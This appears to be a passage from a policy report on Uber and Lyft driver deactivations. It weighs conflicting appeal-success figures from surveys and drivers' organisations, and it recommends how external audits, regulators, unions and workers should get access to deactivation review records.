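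Reported success rates contrast most sharply in New York. Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, describes an analysis by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, of nearly 350 surveys that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had collected from deactivated drivers. Of the 154 Uber drivers who tried to appeal, 95% reported no success. The Independent Drivers Guild, another drivers' organisation, replied that its process had reinstated more than 4,000 New York drivers in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened. According to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, the Guild suggested that fraud might explain the survey responses, and Uber could not confirm the 4,000 figure.

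Both rates could be accurate. A survey of deactivated drivers probably misses many who quickly got their accounts back, while an organisation that represents drivers may open only the cases it expects to win. The Guild's figures imply that it opened about 4,400 cases, but they don't show how many drivers asked for help and didn't get it.

The Drivers Union in Washington State has a similarly high success rate, which Nagaraj Rao and colleagues put at 80% for July 2021 to December 2023. In their introduction, they describe this as the share of deactivations that platforms overturn on appeal, but they later limit it to drivers who qualified for representation. The difference matters because a union that turns away weak cases will win a larger share of the cases it takes. Chicago's register counts removed drivers whether or not they appealed, and fewer than 4% of them returned.

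Human Rights Watch's 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas did not depend on which cases a representative accepted. Forty of the workers had experienced deactivation, and nearly half of those said the platform eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the workers reported their own outcomes, and Human Rights Watch did not select them at random and says the results don't generalise. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. More than a third of the deactivated workers could not work out how to appeal, which is further reason to investigate unappealed cases.

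Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group, and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organisation, surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California for *Fired by An App* (2023). Two-thirds had been deactivated, with rates of 69% among drivers of colour and 57% among white drivers. The gap is a good reason to compare audit results between groups, but it does not show that wrongful deactivations were more common among drivers of colour, because the percentages include justified ones. Drivers who had lost their accounts may also have been more eager to respond.

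The same survey found that 30% of deactivated drivers received no explanation. The figure was 15% in the Action Center on Race and the Economy's survey, as Futurism reports, and a third in the Texas survey. All three surveys suggest that missing explanations are a real problem, but none provides a reliable national rate.

Platforms' disclosures tend to emphasise speed. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* quotes an Uber spokesperson saying the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days, and also describes a courier, McDougall, whose successful appeal took several months. Both can be true, since 1% of 1,500 appeals is 15 appeals. But a standard rejection after ten minutes can also count as "resolved". A more useful figure would be how long workers who won their appeals went without access, including the slowest tenth.

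The 99% also depends on what Uber counts as an appeal. If a company does not treat a driver's messages to customer support as an appeal, its statistics will include neither the wait nor the result. Wallace (2026) reports in *USA* that Rideshare Drivers United, in a lawsuit filed on 20 April 2026, alleges that Uber does not provide the appeals process required by Proposition 22, California's 2020 law on app-based drivers. Uber disputes the claim.

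### Who should see the records

The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the people who review decisions as well as the software. One reason is that staff may put their employer's interests first, as professionals did in a hiring and lending experiment the paper describes. An outside auditor may feel some of the same pressure if the company pays them and can replace them, so a regulator or a joint committee of the company and the union could appoint the auditor.

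The auditor should draw the sample from a complete log of account restrictions, because a list of appeals compiled by the company could omit complaints that support staff closed. The auditor also needs the original flags, the rules in force at the time, recordings, reviewers' notes and the times of any changes to them. The union can test whether the log is complete by looking in it for drivers who came to the union for help.

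A regulator should have the same access, and the power to demand records that the company withholds. Unions need the totals for each measure, the audit method and the results. They can see individual files if the worker agrees and the company removes details that identify complainants. The EU directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and unions can use these evaluations to ask for this information. Totals can identify people if a category is very small, such as two Somali-speaking couriers in one town, so the company should combine small groups before publishing the totals.

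Workers should be able to see the record of their own review, including whom the reviewer contacted and when. Sharing these records also makes reviews harder to fake. An auditor can send a sample of workers the dates of the calls in their files and ask whether those calls took place and what they were about.

An audit's findings go out of date as a company changes its software, rules and staff. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without it could make the effects on people worse. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should reconsider their oversight procedures whenever they update the system. For a platform, that would mean repeating the test after a major change to its fraud detection, using closed cases the reviewers have not seen.
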